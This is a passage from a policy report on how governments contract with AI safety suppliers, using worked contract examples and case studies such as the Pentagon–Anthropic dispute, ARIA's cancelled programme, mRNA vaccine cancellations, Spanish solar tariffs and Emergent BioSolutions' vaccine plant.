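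ARIA moved the £18 million to its work on tools, where it paid for a wider scope and faster delivery. The original plan was made in the hope of an international agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". In May 2026 Ammann, who had taken over the programme, said such an agreement had become less likely in the time available, and gave this as a further reason for the programme's turn to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

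ARIA broke no contract for the £18 million, because it had not awarded one. Applicants lost the time they had spent on their bids and the chance of winning. If ARIA had signed a contract, it might have had to pay for research it expected to get free from commercial AI developers. Keeping the freedom to stop was probably sensible, but this is uncertain because the decision rested on a forecast. ARIA had also wanted the winner to develop better standards of governance and security, which more capable models do not provide by themselves.

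The episode is a warning to suppliers whose product is a research capability. Dalrymple and Ammann also wrote the proposal for a chip verification device, so even strong supporters of AI safety research may cancel part of it when the technology changes. Hardware is less exposed to this risk, because a better model may help someone design a device faster but cannot replace the thousands of devices that a government needs to install.

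### Contract terms that share the risk

Suppose the rival appears after the device firm has delivered 2,000 of its 6,000 devices, and the government still needs the other 4,000. The table shows the government's total bill for 6,000 devices, including any exit payment, and the device firm's profit after development costs.

| Terms | Rival charges £1,000: government pays | Firm's result | Rival charges £3,000: government pays | Firm's result |
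|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government can leave without paying | £14m | −£6m | £22m | −£6m |
| Government must buy all 6,000 | £30m | £6m | £30m | £6m |
| Exit payment of £3,000 per undelivered device | £26m | £6m | £30m | £6m |
| 4,000 guaranteed, then a price review | £22m | £0 | £26m | £2m |

The government pays least if it can leave the commitment freely, but a firm that expects this will not develop the device. If the government guarantees to buy 4,000 devices and can review the price of the last 2,000, the firm is sure to recover its costs if the device works. When a cheaper rival appears, the firm can match its price or lose those 2,000 sales. It would match a price of £3,000 and earn £1,000 a device, but it could not match £1,000. If the firm expected a 50% chance of the £1,000 rival and otherwise no rival, its expected profit would be £3 million instead of £6 million, so it might ask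 for a higher opening price to compensate for the risk.

A price review can go wrong if the rival's offer isn't comparable, as mask makers would argue about masks priced at one cent. The contract should therefore count only devices that have passed the same acceptance test, from a rival that can deliver the quantity the government needs. The adjustment can also favour the buyer when the supplier does unexpectedly well. Unocal's contract, as amended in 1985, required it to give the government a share of the project's after-tax cash flow once the total passed $225 million in 1985 dollars.

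Suppliers should get these terms at the start, since later changes may help only the buyer. In 1990 Congress authorized the Treasury to modify the shale oil contract, but only if the changes did not increase the government's costs, its financial exposure, or the support per barrel.

An upgrade duty requires the supplier to keep its product competitive. The 1985 amendment offered Unocal up to $500 million in additional price and loan guarantees if it added equipment to burn its waste shale for energy. Unocal could drop the upgrade if it expected construction to cost more than $286 million or the real return to be less than 18%. The Treasury had no similar right to withdraw when oil became cheap, and had to provide the support as long as Unocal met the terms. Congress's auditors recommended withdrawing the offer if Unocal failed to meet those terms.

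Senator Howard Metzenbaum and others also sued to block the $500 million, although nobody had challenged the original $400 million, according to the Los Angeles Times (1987). The extra money seems to have lapsed, since reports of the plant's closure in 1991 gave Unocal's maximum as $400 million.

Both sides of an AI safety contract should have such limits. The device firm might agree to spend up to £2 million on adapting its product to the next chip, and the government could then pay any excess or cancel the upgrade. A monitoring company could include updates for new models in its annual price. Neither promise would help much if a rival offered a completely different method, and a small company could easily promise more upgrades than it can afford.

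Using several suppliers gives the government a choice if one falls behind. ARIA's 2026 cybersecurity call offers three to six teams £2.5 million to £3.5 million each to build software with mathematically proven security, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026). A separate team will attack every system in each round of work, and ARIA expected to keep admitting new teams until early 2027. ARIA can therefore compare methods as AI improves without depending on one £18 million award.

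Buying from several suppliers is expensive for hardware. If two firms each spent £12 million on development and sold 3,000 devices, each would need £6,000 a device to break even, compared with £4,000 for one firm selling all 6,000. The government would pay at least £36 million instead of £24 million. That might be worth it if a single firm had a high chance of failing. The case for several suppliers is much stronger for most evaluations and software, because each supplier needs less money to start.

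A government can also guarantee fewer purchases each year. If it needs 2,000 devices a year, it could guarantee 2,000 in the first year, 1,400 in the second and 600 in the third. The firm would still be sure of selling the 4,000 it needs to sell, and most of the purchases not guaranteed would come in the third year, when a cheaper device is most likely to exist.

For software, the guaranteed payment should fall faster. The monitoring company could charge £3.5 million in the first year and £500,000 in each of the next two, the same total as three payments of £1.5 million. It would recover its development costs before anyone could copy the product, and a rival would have little room to undercut the later price. As with Gavi's early top-up, the buyer would bear more of the risk.

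## When a government changes its policy

Price reviews and upgrade duties help a supplier survive a cheaper rival, but they don't protect it when the customer no longer wants the technology or no longer wants to deal with the company. The US government made one decision of each kind in 2025 and 2026, the first about a vaccine with promising early results and the second about an AI model that its own officials had praised.

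### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The court did not mention a guaranteed minimum.

Anthropic's terms for military users had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered officials to put wording similar to "all lawful uses" in every contract for AI services.

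On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which lets the Pentagon shut a company out of sensitive systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do any business with the company. The following week he signed formal designations under two laws.

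Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, pointed out that the Pentagon did not use the ordinary procurement channels for winding down its relationship with Anthropic. Using them would have been simpler and would normally have cost the Pentagon no more than a termination settlement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

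The ban threatened much more than the agreement's $200 million ceiling. Anthropic estimated that if the ban took full effect, it would lose 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and billions of dollars of revenue in 2026. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the ban, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. Government lawyers later described a narrower ban, telling the California court that military contractors could still use Claude for other work, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

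A termination settlement does not cover losses of this kind. Suppose the device firm from the earlier examples also expects a £10 million margin on sales to data centres that work for the military. If the government cancels its own order and refunds the £12 million development cost, the firm still earns the £10 million. If the government also bars its contractors from buying the device, the firm gets the same refund but earns no profit.

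Under Secretary Emil Michael set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo. He argued that AI models are easy to manipulate and that Anthropic could alter or disable Claude during a war. He also accused the company of seeking a say in military operations and of using the negotiations for publicity. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which supported the government in court, argued more broadly that a company may decline the military's business but cannot become part of military systems and keep a veto over lawful operations.

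Anthropic said that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance AI makes possible. It gave the California court evidence that it cannot see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the government did not rebut this evidence. It also argued that the government was punishing it for its public statements. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a new contract.

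Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the designations rested on different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the bans that month and ruled mostly for the company on 27 August. She found that officials had retaliated against speech protected by the First Amendment and denied Anthropic a fair hearing beforehand. However, she left the Pentagon free to choose other suppliers and end its contracts lawfully.

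The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, sided with the Pentagon on the other designation. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. It weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judicial interference in military supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

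The law in that case covers the risk that someone may sabotage a system "or otherwise manipulate" it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority did not require malice and found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The majority also concluded that the Pentagon had acted because the negotiations failed, not because of Anthropic's public statements. Judge Lin had found the opposite.

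On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

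The Pentagon missed its own six-month deadline to stop using Claude. Claude was part of Maven, the Pentagon's main system for sorting intelligence, and some staff were still using Claude the week before the department announced that it had stopped, according to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, which drew on BBC reporting. The announcement, reported in MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*, came eight months after the designation. The difficulty of removing Claude only delayed the loss of the customer by some weeks.

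Neither lawsuit has brought Anthropic any money. It had asked the California court to lift the bans, and in August the government was still arguing that it had not yet terminated the company's contracts. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Anthropic could at least raise money from investors during the dispute, but a small evaluator might not be able to.

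Anthropic was selling general-purpose models, so the case does not measure demand for AI safety tools. The Pentagon signed agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI during the dispute, and its demand for AI does not seem to have fallen. The case is evidence that suppliers face political risk, because a government can refuse to buy from a particular company while still wanting the type of product it sells.

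### The mRNA cancellations

On 17 January 2025, three days before Trump returned to office, the US health department announced about $590 million for Moderna to develop vaccines against bird flu and other flu strains that might cause a pandemic. The vaccines use mRNA, which instructs the body's cells to make a harmless piece of a virus. With an earlier award of $176 million, the department's support came to about $766 million.

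The department cancelled the late-stage support and its own right to buy the vaccine in May 2025. It said that mRNA technology remained under-tested and that further investment was not scientifically or ethically justifiable. The same day, Moderna announced early results from a trial of about 300 healthy adults, 98% of whom had reached an antibody level that researchers associate with protection. Although a trial of that size cannot show how well a vaccine prevents disease or reveal rare side effects, nothing in the results suggested that the vaccine had failed.

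Moderna does not appear to have sued, and the amount it recovered for the cancelled work is apparently not public. In December 2025 the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international body that funds vaccines, promised up to $54.3 million towards a final-stage trial. That saved the project but was only about 9% of what the department had announced in January.

In August 2025 the department began to wind down 22 other mRNA projects worth nearly $500 million. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said mRNA vaccines failed to protect effectively against infections such as COVID-19 and flu. Many scientists objected that the vaccines prevent severe illness and death much better than they prevent mild infections, which is also true of ordinary flu vaccines.

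How a supplier fared depended on how far along it was. The department turned down proposals from companies including Pfizer and Sanofi, which had no contracts to enforce. It ended contracts with Emory University and Tiba Biotech, although Tiba said its project was a treatment that used a different kind of RNA. In several other contracts, it removed only the mRNA work. It let some final-stage contracts finish, including those with Arcturus and Amplitude, to avoid wasting money taxpayers had already spent.

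A government saves less by stopping a project that is nearly complete, although the money already spent is itself a poor reason to continue. If it is paying for the device firm's £12 million of development, it saves £9 million by leaving after spending £3 million, but only £1 million by leaving after spending £11 million. Moderna's project was called late-stage, but most of the expensive trials were still to come. A supplier that expects an election should therefore try to finish the costly part of the work, and be paid for it, before polling day.

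### Spain's solar tariffs

Spain's solar investors thought they had a firmer commitment than Moderna, which had to rely on an agreement that the department could end. The law set the price of electricity from plants they had already built. Under a 2007 decree, most solar plants could sell their electricity for 42 to 44 cents a kilowatt-hour, many times the market price, for 25 years, and at a lower rate after that. By the end of 2008, investors had built roughly nine times the capacity the government had planned for 2010.

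Consumers' bills did not cover the cost of the electricity system, and the accumulated shortfall eventually passed €25 billion. In 2010 the government limited the number of hours a year for which a plant could earn the full tariff. A one-megawatt plant with fixed panels might have produced 1,500 megawatt-hours a year, but could now sell only 1,250 of them at the tariff and the rest at the market price. If the tariff was €420 per megawatt-hour and the market price €50, the plant's annual income fell by 15%, from €630,000 to about €537,500.

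In 2013 the government replaced the tariff, even for existing plants, with payments that would give a standard plant a return of about 7.4% a year before tax over its whole life, counting what the plant had already earned. That is a respectable return for an investor without debt, but many owners had borrowed heavily against the original tariff.

Spain's Constitutional Court and Supreme Court upheld the main reforms in 2015 and 2016, so tens of thousands of Spanish households that had put savings into solar plants had little redress. Foreign investors could go to arbitration under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects energy investments. Spain won some of those cases, including an early one about the 2010 changes. From 2017, most tribunals held that Spain could adjust its support but could not scrap the whole scheme for plants already running. In 2019 one tribunal awarded the American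 company NextEra €290.6 million.

Spain then refused to pay. It argued that compensation would be unlawful state aid under European Union law, and in March 2025 the European Commission agreed with respect to one award of about €101 million. By then investors had won more than two dozen awards worth roughly €1.5 billion before interest. They have pursued Spanish assets in several countries, and courts in Australia and Britain have recognised awards against Spain. The first reported payment, in 2025, was about €32 million, or about 2% of the total, on an award that had belonged to the Japanese company JGC. The lawyers Rodrik and Zeckhauser consulted in the 1980s thought that states generally obeyed arbitration awards, but Spain has mostly not paid.

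### Britain's contracts for difference

Britain supports many of its wind and solar farms through contracts for difference. A generator agrees a strike price, say £90 per megawatt-hour. If the market price is £60, a government-owned company pays the generator the £30 difference. If the market price rises to £120, the generator pays the company £30.

| | Spain's 2007 tariff | Britain's contract for difference |
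|---|---|---|
| Source of the promise | Government decree | Private-law contract with a government-owned company |
| Who bears the cost | Consumers and, through the shortfall, the electricity system | Electricity suppliers, through a levy that they pass on to customers |
| Length | 25 years at the full rate | Traditionally 15 years, now 20 for some technologies |
| If market prices rise | Generator keeps the tariff | Generator pays back anything above the strike price |
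| If the law changes | No agreed compensation | Compensation for many unforeseen changes aimed at these generators |
| Later treatment | Cut in 2010, abolished in 2013 | No known cut to the price in a signed contract |

Britain signed the first of these contracts in 2014 and has since had seven prime ministers and a change of governing party. But its record is hard to compare with Spain's, because no British government has faced the same financial pressure to get out of the contracts. A better test is how Britain has treated generators that depend on its older, statutory subsidies.

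Those generators have done worse. In 2015 the government ended a tax exemption for renewable electricity with 24 days' notice, and the courts rejected a challenge by the power companies Drax and Infinis. In 2023 it introduced a 45% levy on revenue above £75 per megawatt-hour, which covered generators on the older subsidy but exempted electricity sold under contracts for difference. In the winter of 2025–26 it moved to link the older subsidies to a measure of inflation that usually rises more slowly.

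The 2023 levy is weaker evidence than it looks, because exempting generators with contracts for difference cost the government very little. They were already handing back the extra revenue from high prices that it wanted to tax. Much of their protection may come from those repayments, since a government has less reason to attack a deal that sometimes pays consumers.

The courts have given signed contracts more protection than expected future business. In 2011 the British government proposed to cut its solar subsidy for new installations sooner than the industry expected, and installers lost work. In *Breyer Group v Department of Energy and Climate Change* (2015), the Court of Appeal held that the installers could seek compensation for losing contracts they had already made, which counted as possessions under human rights law, but not for losing contracts they only hoped to win.

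A legislature can still override a contract. In 2018 a new government in the Canadian province of Ontario cancelled more than 750 renewable energy contracts. Most of the projects were at an early stage, but the government also passed a law to stop White Pines, a wind farm already under construction. The law compensated the developer for its costs but not for its lost profit. Cancelling all these contracts cost the province about C$231 million. The suppliers did much better than most of Spain's solar investors, although they still lost their projects.

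British contracts are also vulnerable, because the government-owned company has to pay generators only as much as it collects through the levy, which depends on legislation. In July 2025 Richard Tice, deputy leader of the opposition party Reform UK, told developers that his party would try to strike down contracts from the next auction. Developers still bid, and in January 2026 the government awarded contracts for a record amount of offshore wind. Investors evidently thought either that Reform would not win or that the contracts would hold.

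On this evidence, a private-law contract protects a supplier better than a subsidy set by statute. The contract identifies who owes the money and can specify what happens if the law changes. A supplier of verification devices should therefore prefer a signed contract to a subsidy scheme that any data centre owner can join, even if the scheme offers a higher price.

### Why AI safety suppliers are exposed

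Governments have quickly changed what they mean by AI safety. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. That June the American equivalent became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The "responsible AI" section of the Pentagon's January 2026 memo called for realism in place of "utopian idealism". A company that had built a tool for detecting racial bias in 2024 would have lost much of its government market in about a year, even if the tool worked well.

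A supplier can reduce this risk by tying its contract to a technical result instead of a policy label. A requirement that the tool record at least 99% of training runs above an agreed size keeps its meaning when ministers change, unlike a requirement that it "support responsible AI". The government may still lose interest in training runs, but it would then have to end the contract openly instead of claiming that the tool had failed.

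A change of policy is more dangerous for a company with few buyers. Moderna could turn to an international funder and had other vaccines to sell. If demand for verification devices depends on a treaty between the United States and China, the collapse of that treaty would remove nearly all the customers at once. Monitoring companies are safer because they also sell to businesses, unless a government scares those customers off, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic's.

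Unlike a vaccine company, an evaluator also sometimes has to give its customer bad news. Suppose a department has promised to put an AI assistant in every job centre, and the evaluator it hired finds that the assistant leaks claimants' medical details. A sensible minister would be grateful for the warning, but one who has already announced the launch might prefer a different evaluator next year.

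American contractors have some legal protection against losing government work because of what they say. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that a rubbish collector who had criticised his county's officials could challenge the loss of his contract under the First Amendment. Courts balance the contractor's right to speak against the government's interest in running its services. But the contractor has to show that officials acted because of the speech. In the Anthropic case, two courts disagreed about the officials' motive even though Trump and Hegseth had denounced the company on social media. An evaluator whose contract expires without public comment from officials would have far less evidence of motive.

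The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could also apply to safety tools. If a maker can be a supply-chain risk because it is able to influence its product, many makers of security software might qualify, since they must keep updating it. The proposed verification device can even disable a chip if someone tampers with it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a cloud provider that threatens to cut off service over an unpaid bill might now be a risk too. The laws cover only certain sensitive systems, and officials will presumably use them rarely, but a supplier can hardly prevent their use through a contract term.

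### Cross-party support and joint purchasing

One reply is that security needs outlast governments. The best example is Britain's institute, which a Conservative government founded in 2023 and the next Labour government kept, with a larger budget. The American centre also survived a change of president and has signed testing agreements with more developers. Work on cyberattacks and biological weapons looks much safer from a change of government than work on fairness, which the two main American parties see very differently.

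But lasting support for an aim does not guarantee the same support for a method or supplier. Both American parties backed pandemic preparedness, and Trump's first administration had paid for Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine. His second administration cancelled mRNA projects while it kept funding pandemic vaccines, including a $500 million programme based on whole inactivated viruses. Britain's promise to buy AI chips survived a change of prime minister, but only as a stated commitment.

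The other reply is that several governments could buy together. Suppose five governments each order 1,200 of the 6,000 devices. Each has a 20% chance of leaving before the first delivery, independently of the others, and owes nothing if it leaves. The firm makes £3,000 on each device and has spent £12 million on development.

| Governments that stay | Devices sold | Firm's result | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
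| 5 | 6,000 | £6.0m | 33% |
| 4 | 4,800 | £2.4m | 41% |
| 3 | 3,600 | −£1.2m | 20% |
| 2 | 2,400 | −£4.8m | 5% |
| 1 or none | 1,200 or none | −£8.4m or −£12m | Under 1% |

The expected profit is £2.4 million, the same as with a single government that had a 20% chance of leaving. The firm is slightly more likely to lose money with five buyers, at 26% instead of 20%, but its usual loss is £1.2 million rather than the full £12 million it would lose if a single buyer left. The cautious founder with £15 million should therefore accept these five buyers, but should refuse a single buyer with a 20% chance of leaving.

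The benefit of having five government customers depends on their leaving for different reasons. An election in one country has little effect on the others, but they are all affected if a treaty collapses or a researcher defeats a device. If all five always left together, the firm would in effect have one customer. The same is nearly true if one of them, most likely the United States, places most of the orders.

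When governments buy jointly, one can refuse to continue even if most of the others stay in the arrangement, as happened with Europe's COVID-19 vaccine purchases. The European Commission negotiated on behalf of the member states, which then ordered and paid for their own doses. In April 2022 Poland, which had more vaccine than it could use, told Pfizer that it would neither take nor pay for more. The Commission and Pfizer agreed in 2023 to reduce deliveries and spread them over several years, but Poland stayed out of the new deal, and Pfizer sued it in Brussels for about €1.3 billion.

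Governments could better protect the firm by agreeing to take over one another's orders. If one of the five left, each of the other four would buy 300 more devices, and the firm would still sell all 6,000. Governments would accept this only if they trusted one another not to leave, or if they all paid in advance, as Gavi's donors did through the World Bank. They would also need to agree on one specification, and security agencies may not want a device that a foreign government helped to choose. Such an agreement would be easiest for close allies that have already agreed to inspect one another's data centres, since they would need compatible equipment anyway.

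## Paying suppliers to keep capacity ready

A government can keep its policy and its supplier and still order far less than the supplier expected. A guaranteed minimum order solves most of this problem for devices, because the buyer can order them early and store them. It works less well for evaluations, because nobody can stockpile evaluations of a model that doesn't exist yet. A government may want two evaluations one year and ten the next, and may need the supplier's team to start within days.

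A capacity payment pays a supplier to keep staff, equipment or production ready, whether or not the buyer uses them. A supplier paid only per unit earns nothing for being available. Towns pay firefighters for capacity so that crews are at the station even in a year without fires.

Capacity payments take several forms. Under a reserved-production contract, a manufacturer keeps a production line free or promises to clear it at short notice. Under a subscription, the buyer pays a fixed annual fee for an existing product, regardless of how much of it they use. A retainer keeps a team of experts on call. With prepaid equipment, the buyer pays for machines or a building at the start, and the supplier maintains them.

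Capacity that a supplier is paid to keep ready may not be ready when it is needed. A production line may look ready even though its staff have never run it at full speed. Experts can resign, and computers bought for this year's AI models may be too small for next year's.

### What a retainer changes

Suppose an evaluation team costs £3 million a year to keep, plus £100,000 for each evaluation, and expects five orders a year. At £700,000 each, five orders bring in £3.5 million, which covers the team's costs. If it gets only two orders, it earns £1.4 million, spends £3.2 million and loses £1.8 million.

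The buyer could instead pay a £3 million retainer plus £100,000 per evaluation, which covers the team's costs at any volume. Or the two sides could share the risk, with a £1.5 million retainer and £400,000 per evaluation.

| Orders in the year | Price per evaluation only: buyer pays | Team's result | Full retainer: buyer pays | Team's result | Half retainer: buyer pays | Team's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
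| 2 | £1.4m | −£1.8m | £3.2m | £0 | £2.3m | −£0.9m |
| 5 | £3.5m | £0 | £3.5m | £0 | £3.5m | £0 |
| 10 | £7.0m | £3.0m | £4.0m | £0 | £5.5m | £1.5m |

If the buyer pays per evaluation, the team earns less in a quiet year and the buyer pays more in a busy one. With the full retainer, the buyer pays for staff even when they are idle. This works out to £1.6 million per evaluation in the quiet year and £400,000 in the busy one, but the buyer's total bill hardly changes, which a finance ministry may well prefer.

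Over these three years, the team would earn £1.2 million more if paid per evaluation than if paid the retainer, provided it survived. But if the quiet year came first, a nonprofit with less than £1.8 million in savings would close before the busy year.

The retainer also encourages the buyer to order evaluations that are worth doing. If each evaluation is priced at £700,000, an official will turn down one worth £300,000 to the public, even if the team is idle and could do it for £100,000. The contract needs an upper limit, say ten evaluations a year, so that orders don't exceed what the team can handle. It should also include a small margin, since a team that only covers its costs never builds up savings.

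The drawback is that a retained team receives most of its money whether its work is good or bad.

### Antibiotic subscriptions in England

Doctors hold new antibiotics in reserve so that bacteria don't become resistant to them. A company paid by the packet therefore earns little from the drugs a health service most wants available. NHS England responded by paying a fixed annual fee, and says it was the first health system to do so.

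NHS England awarded contracts for two drugs in the pilot, one to Pfizer (*Provision of an Existing Antimicrobial to the NHS in England*, 2022) and one to Shionogi (*Provision of a new antimicrobial to the NHS in England*, 2022). Each company was to receive £10 million a year, the most the pilot allowed, for three years at first and up to ten in total. NICE, which advises the NHS on whether treatments are worth their cost, estimated each drug's health benefits to the whole population. It tried to include benefits that an ordinary assessment leaves out, such as keeping other antibiotics effective.

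The expanded scheme replaced this analysis with a points system. A panel of experts recruited by NICE scores each drug against published criteria, and the score determines the fee. The table uses England's fees from NHS England's *Antimicrobial products subscription model*. The other British nations set their own.

| Share of the maximum score | Annual fee | First three years | Fifteen years at the same fee |
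|---|---|---|---|
| 80% or more | £20m | £60m | £300m |
| 70–79% | £15m | £45m | £225m |
| 60–69% | £10m | £30m | £150m |
| 50–59% | £5m | £15m | £75m |
| Below 50% | No subscription | – | – |

Contracts last three years, and the NHS may extend them by up to three years at a time, to a maximum of 15 years in total. The NHS intends to keep extending them until a drug loses its patent or other legal exclusivity. But it can move a drug to a higher or lower fee band during the contract, and can end the contract if it decides the drug is no longer worth a subscription. The maker of a top-rated drug might therefore hope for £300 million over 15 years, but should not borrow against more than the £60 million due in the first three, and that amount could also fall.

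NHS England opened the first tender in August 2024, with a budget of £100 million a year, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Expanded ‘subscription model’ for new antibiotics to be funded with £100m*. That would pay for five top-rated drugs or 20 in the lowest band. Part of the payment depends on performance, such as reliable supply and careful use, and companies cannot reward sales staff for selling more antibiotics. In August 2026, NHS England's *Evaluation of antibiotic products for antimicrobial subscription model scheme* (2026) recorded an agreement for NICE to help evaluate products in the tender, so the scheme was still active then.

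The pilot's published lessons are mainly about procurement. NHS England concluded that it had a workable contract and didn't need long negotiations with each bidder. It does not appear to have published results on whether the payments improved supply or led companies to develop more antibiotics. Any effect on research would be hard to detect, because Britain is a small part of the world market and a new drug takes many years to develop. Companies can apply only if they have recently licensed a drug or expect a licence soon, typically within 12 months. A company with an early-stage drug therefore has no promise from the NHS, just as companies still developing a vaccine had no claim on Gavi's fund.

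Monitoring software is probably the AI safety tool best suited to a subscription. An agency that pays for each conversation the software checks has a reason to check fewer. With a fixed fee, the agency can monitor all its systems and pay extra only for computing.

### The PASTEUR Act

The PASTEUR Act, a bill in the US Congress, would create a much larger version of the English scheme. Companies with important new antibiotics and antifungals would receive $75 million to $300 million a year, according to AMR Action Fund's *CIDRAP*. The Office of Rep. Buddy Carter's *PASTEUR Act 2026 One Pager* (2026) puts the total at $6 billion, enough to fund four drugs for five years each at the highest rate.

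The PASTEUR Act would protect suppliers better than England does in one respect. A drug's contract would stay in force even if the government later removed the microbe the drug targets from its list of threats, according to AMR.Solutions' *House PASTEUR Act of 2026 Section by Section* (2026). Evaluators on retainer would benefit from a similar term, since governments often revise their lists of AI risks.

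Congress has not passed the bill. Members first introduced it in 2020 and have reintroduced it since, but it had not received a floor vote by February 2026, as CIDRAP's *Updated PASTEUR Act reintroduced in Congress to boost antibiotic development* reported. The latest House version went to two committees on 4 February, according to LegiScan's *Comments* (2026), and senators introduced theirs on 24 June. Neither chamber appears to have voted on the bill by early December 2026, and both versions will lapse when this Congress ends in January.

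The Office of Senator Young (2026) says many innovative antibiotic companies have gone bankrupt in recent years. A company that started work in 2020 because it expected the Act to pass would still have had no contract to sign six years later.

### Emergent's vaccine factory

The main American example of paying for readiness went badly wrong. After the 2009 swine flu pandemic, when vaccine arrived too late to stop the virus from spreading, the US health department paid for three sites that could produce vaccines in an emergency. Emergent BioSolutions, which had bought VaxGen's unfinished anthrax vaccine in 2008, ran one of them in Baltimore's Bayview area. The government spent about $137 million under Emergent's basic contract and the company contributed $62 million, according to GAO's *Medical Countermeasure Development*.

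The department distinguished capacity (buildings and equipment) from capability (the skills, materials and quality control needed to make vaccines reliably). It got more capacity than capability. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) reports that an internal review found the sites never became able to produce quickly at large scale because they had too little regular work. The department had no dedicated funds for such work, and the sites struggled to attract other manufacturers.

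In May 2020 the department gave Emergent a contract to reserve and expand its capacity for COVID-19 vaccines. The contract was eventually worth about $651 million, including $542 million for reserving capacity. The department paid Emergent more than $27 million a month and owed this fee even if it used none of that month's capacity. If the department did use the capacity, the fee counted towards the cost of production.

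Emergent set the fee by estimating how many batches it could make and the price of each, according to the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Preliminary Findings from Investigation into Emergent BioSolutions, Inc* (2021). Its finance chief told investors that the reservation itself involved "minimal costs". In the evaluation example, the equivalent would be charging £7 million a year, the price of ten evaluations, for a team that costs £3 million to keep.

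The contract required Emergent to keep the plant ready for production to FDA standards, but officials already had evidence that it was not ready. In April 2020, before the award, government inspectors reported failures in its quality systems, untrained employees and weak protection against contamination. In June the FDA told Emergent that it did not consider the company ready for commercial production. That summer Emergent reported that most of its staff were temporary workers with little or no pharmaceutical experience, according to the subcommittee's final report, *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022).

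Emergent was making vaccines for both AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson. Microbes ruined several batches in late 2020, which AstraZeneca's experts blamed partly on poor cleaning. In early 2021, material from AstraZeneca's vaccine contaminated a batch of Johnson & Johnson's. Johnson & Johnson discovered the contamination in March. In February, Emergent employees had removed the warning tags from two suspect containers about an hour before an FDA tour and put them back that evening.

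The government halted production in April 2021. It initially withheld $18.5 million of the monthly fee, the share for two manufacturing areas, and later decided that it owed Emergent nothing more. Production resumed in August, but none of the new batches was used. By August 2022 the losses had reached about 525 million doses, according to *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Reveal that Quality Failures by Emergent BioSolutions* (Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, 2022). About 60 million of these had expired in quarantine. The FDA released roughly 180 million other doses from the plant as safe.

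The department ended the contract in November 2021. It could have terminated for default, but it agreed with Emergent to terminate for convenience to avoid a long legal dispute. Public figures for what Emergent received differ. The health department told the subcommittee it had paid $330 million, which would have saved taxpayers about $320 million. Emergent BioSolutions' *Form 8-K* (2021), a filing with the financial regulator, said the two sides had reduced the contract's value only to $470.9 million.

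A final settlement might explain the difference of about $141 million between the company's figure and the department's. Emergent BioSolutions reported collecting $155.7 million at the end of the partnership, although that sum may also include money from the basic contract. If the company's filing is right, Emergent received about 72% of the contract price and the government saved $180 million. Even by the department's figure, Emergent received about half the contract price.

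Emergent said it had proposed the termination, and in *Emergent and HHS Agree to End CIADM Arrangement* it criticised how the government had run and funded the programme. GAO's findings partly support this complaint, but a shortage of orders doesn't explain hiding warning tags from inspectors. The subcommittee's Democratic majority staff wrote its reports on a contract that a Republican administration had signed, but the reports rely heavily on Emergent's own emails, and inspectors from Canada, South Africa and the European Union also found the plant below standard in 2022.

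In May 2020 there were few spare vaccine factories, and a reservation fee was small compared with the cost of a longer pandemic. The government therefore had good reason to reserve Emergent's plant, but much less reason to pay the full monthly fee before the plant had passed an inspection. Kremer and colleagues had warned that a firm paid directly for a factory might build a poor one, and Emergent's contract carried a similar risk.

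### Europe's reserved factories

The European Union has its own network of reserved vaccine factories, called EU FAB. In June 2023 its health agency, HaDEA, announced a framework contract with Pfizer, the Dutch company Bilthoven Biologicals, the Spanish company Hipra, and a Spanish partnership of CZ Vaccines and Reig Jofre. Together, the four suppliers reserve capacity for 325 million doses a year.

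In normal times the companies must keep their plants up to date, train their staff and monitor their supply chains, according to HaDEA's *Framework contract signed under EU4Health to guarantee a fast response* (2023). In an emergency the European Commission can activate the network and buy vaccines under separate purchase contracts, so the reservation fee doesn't guarantee any sales.

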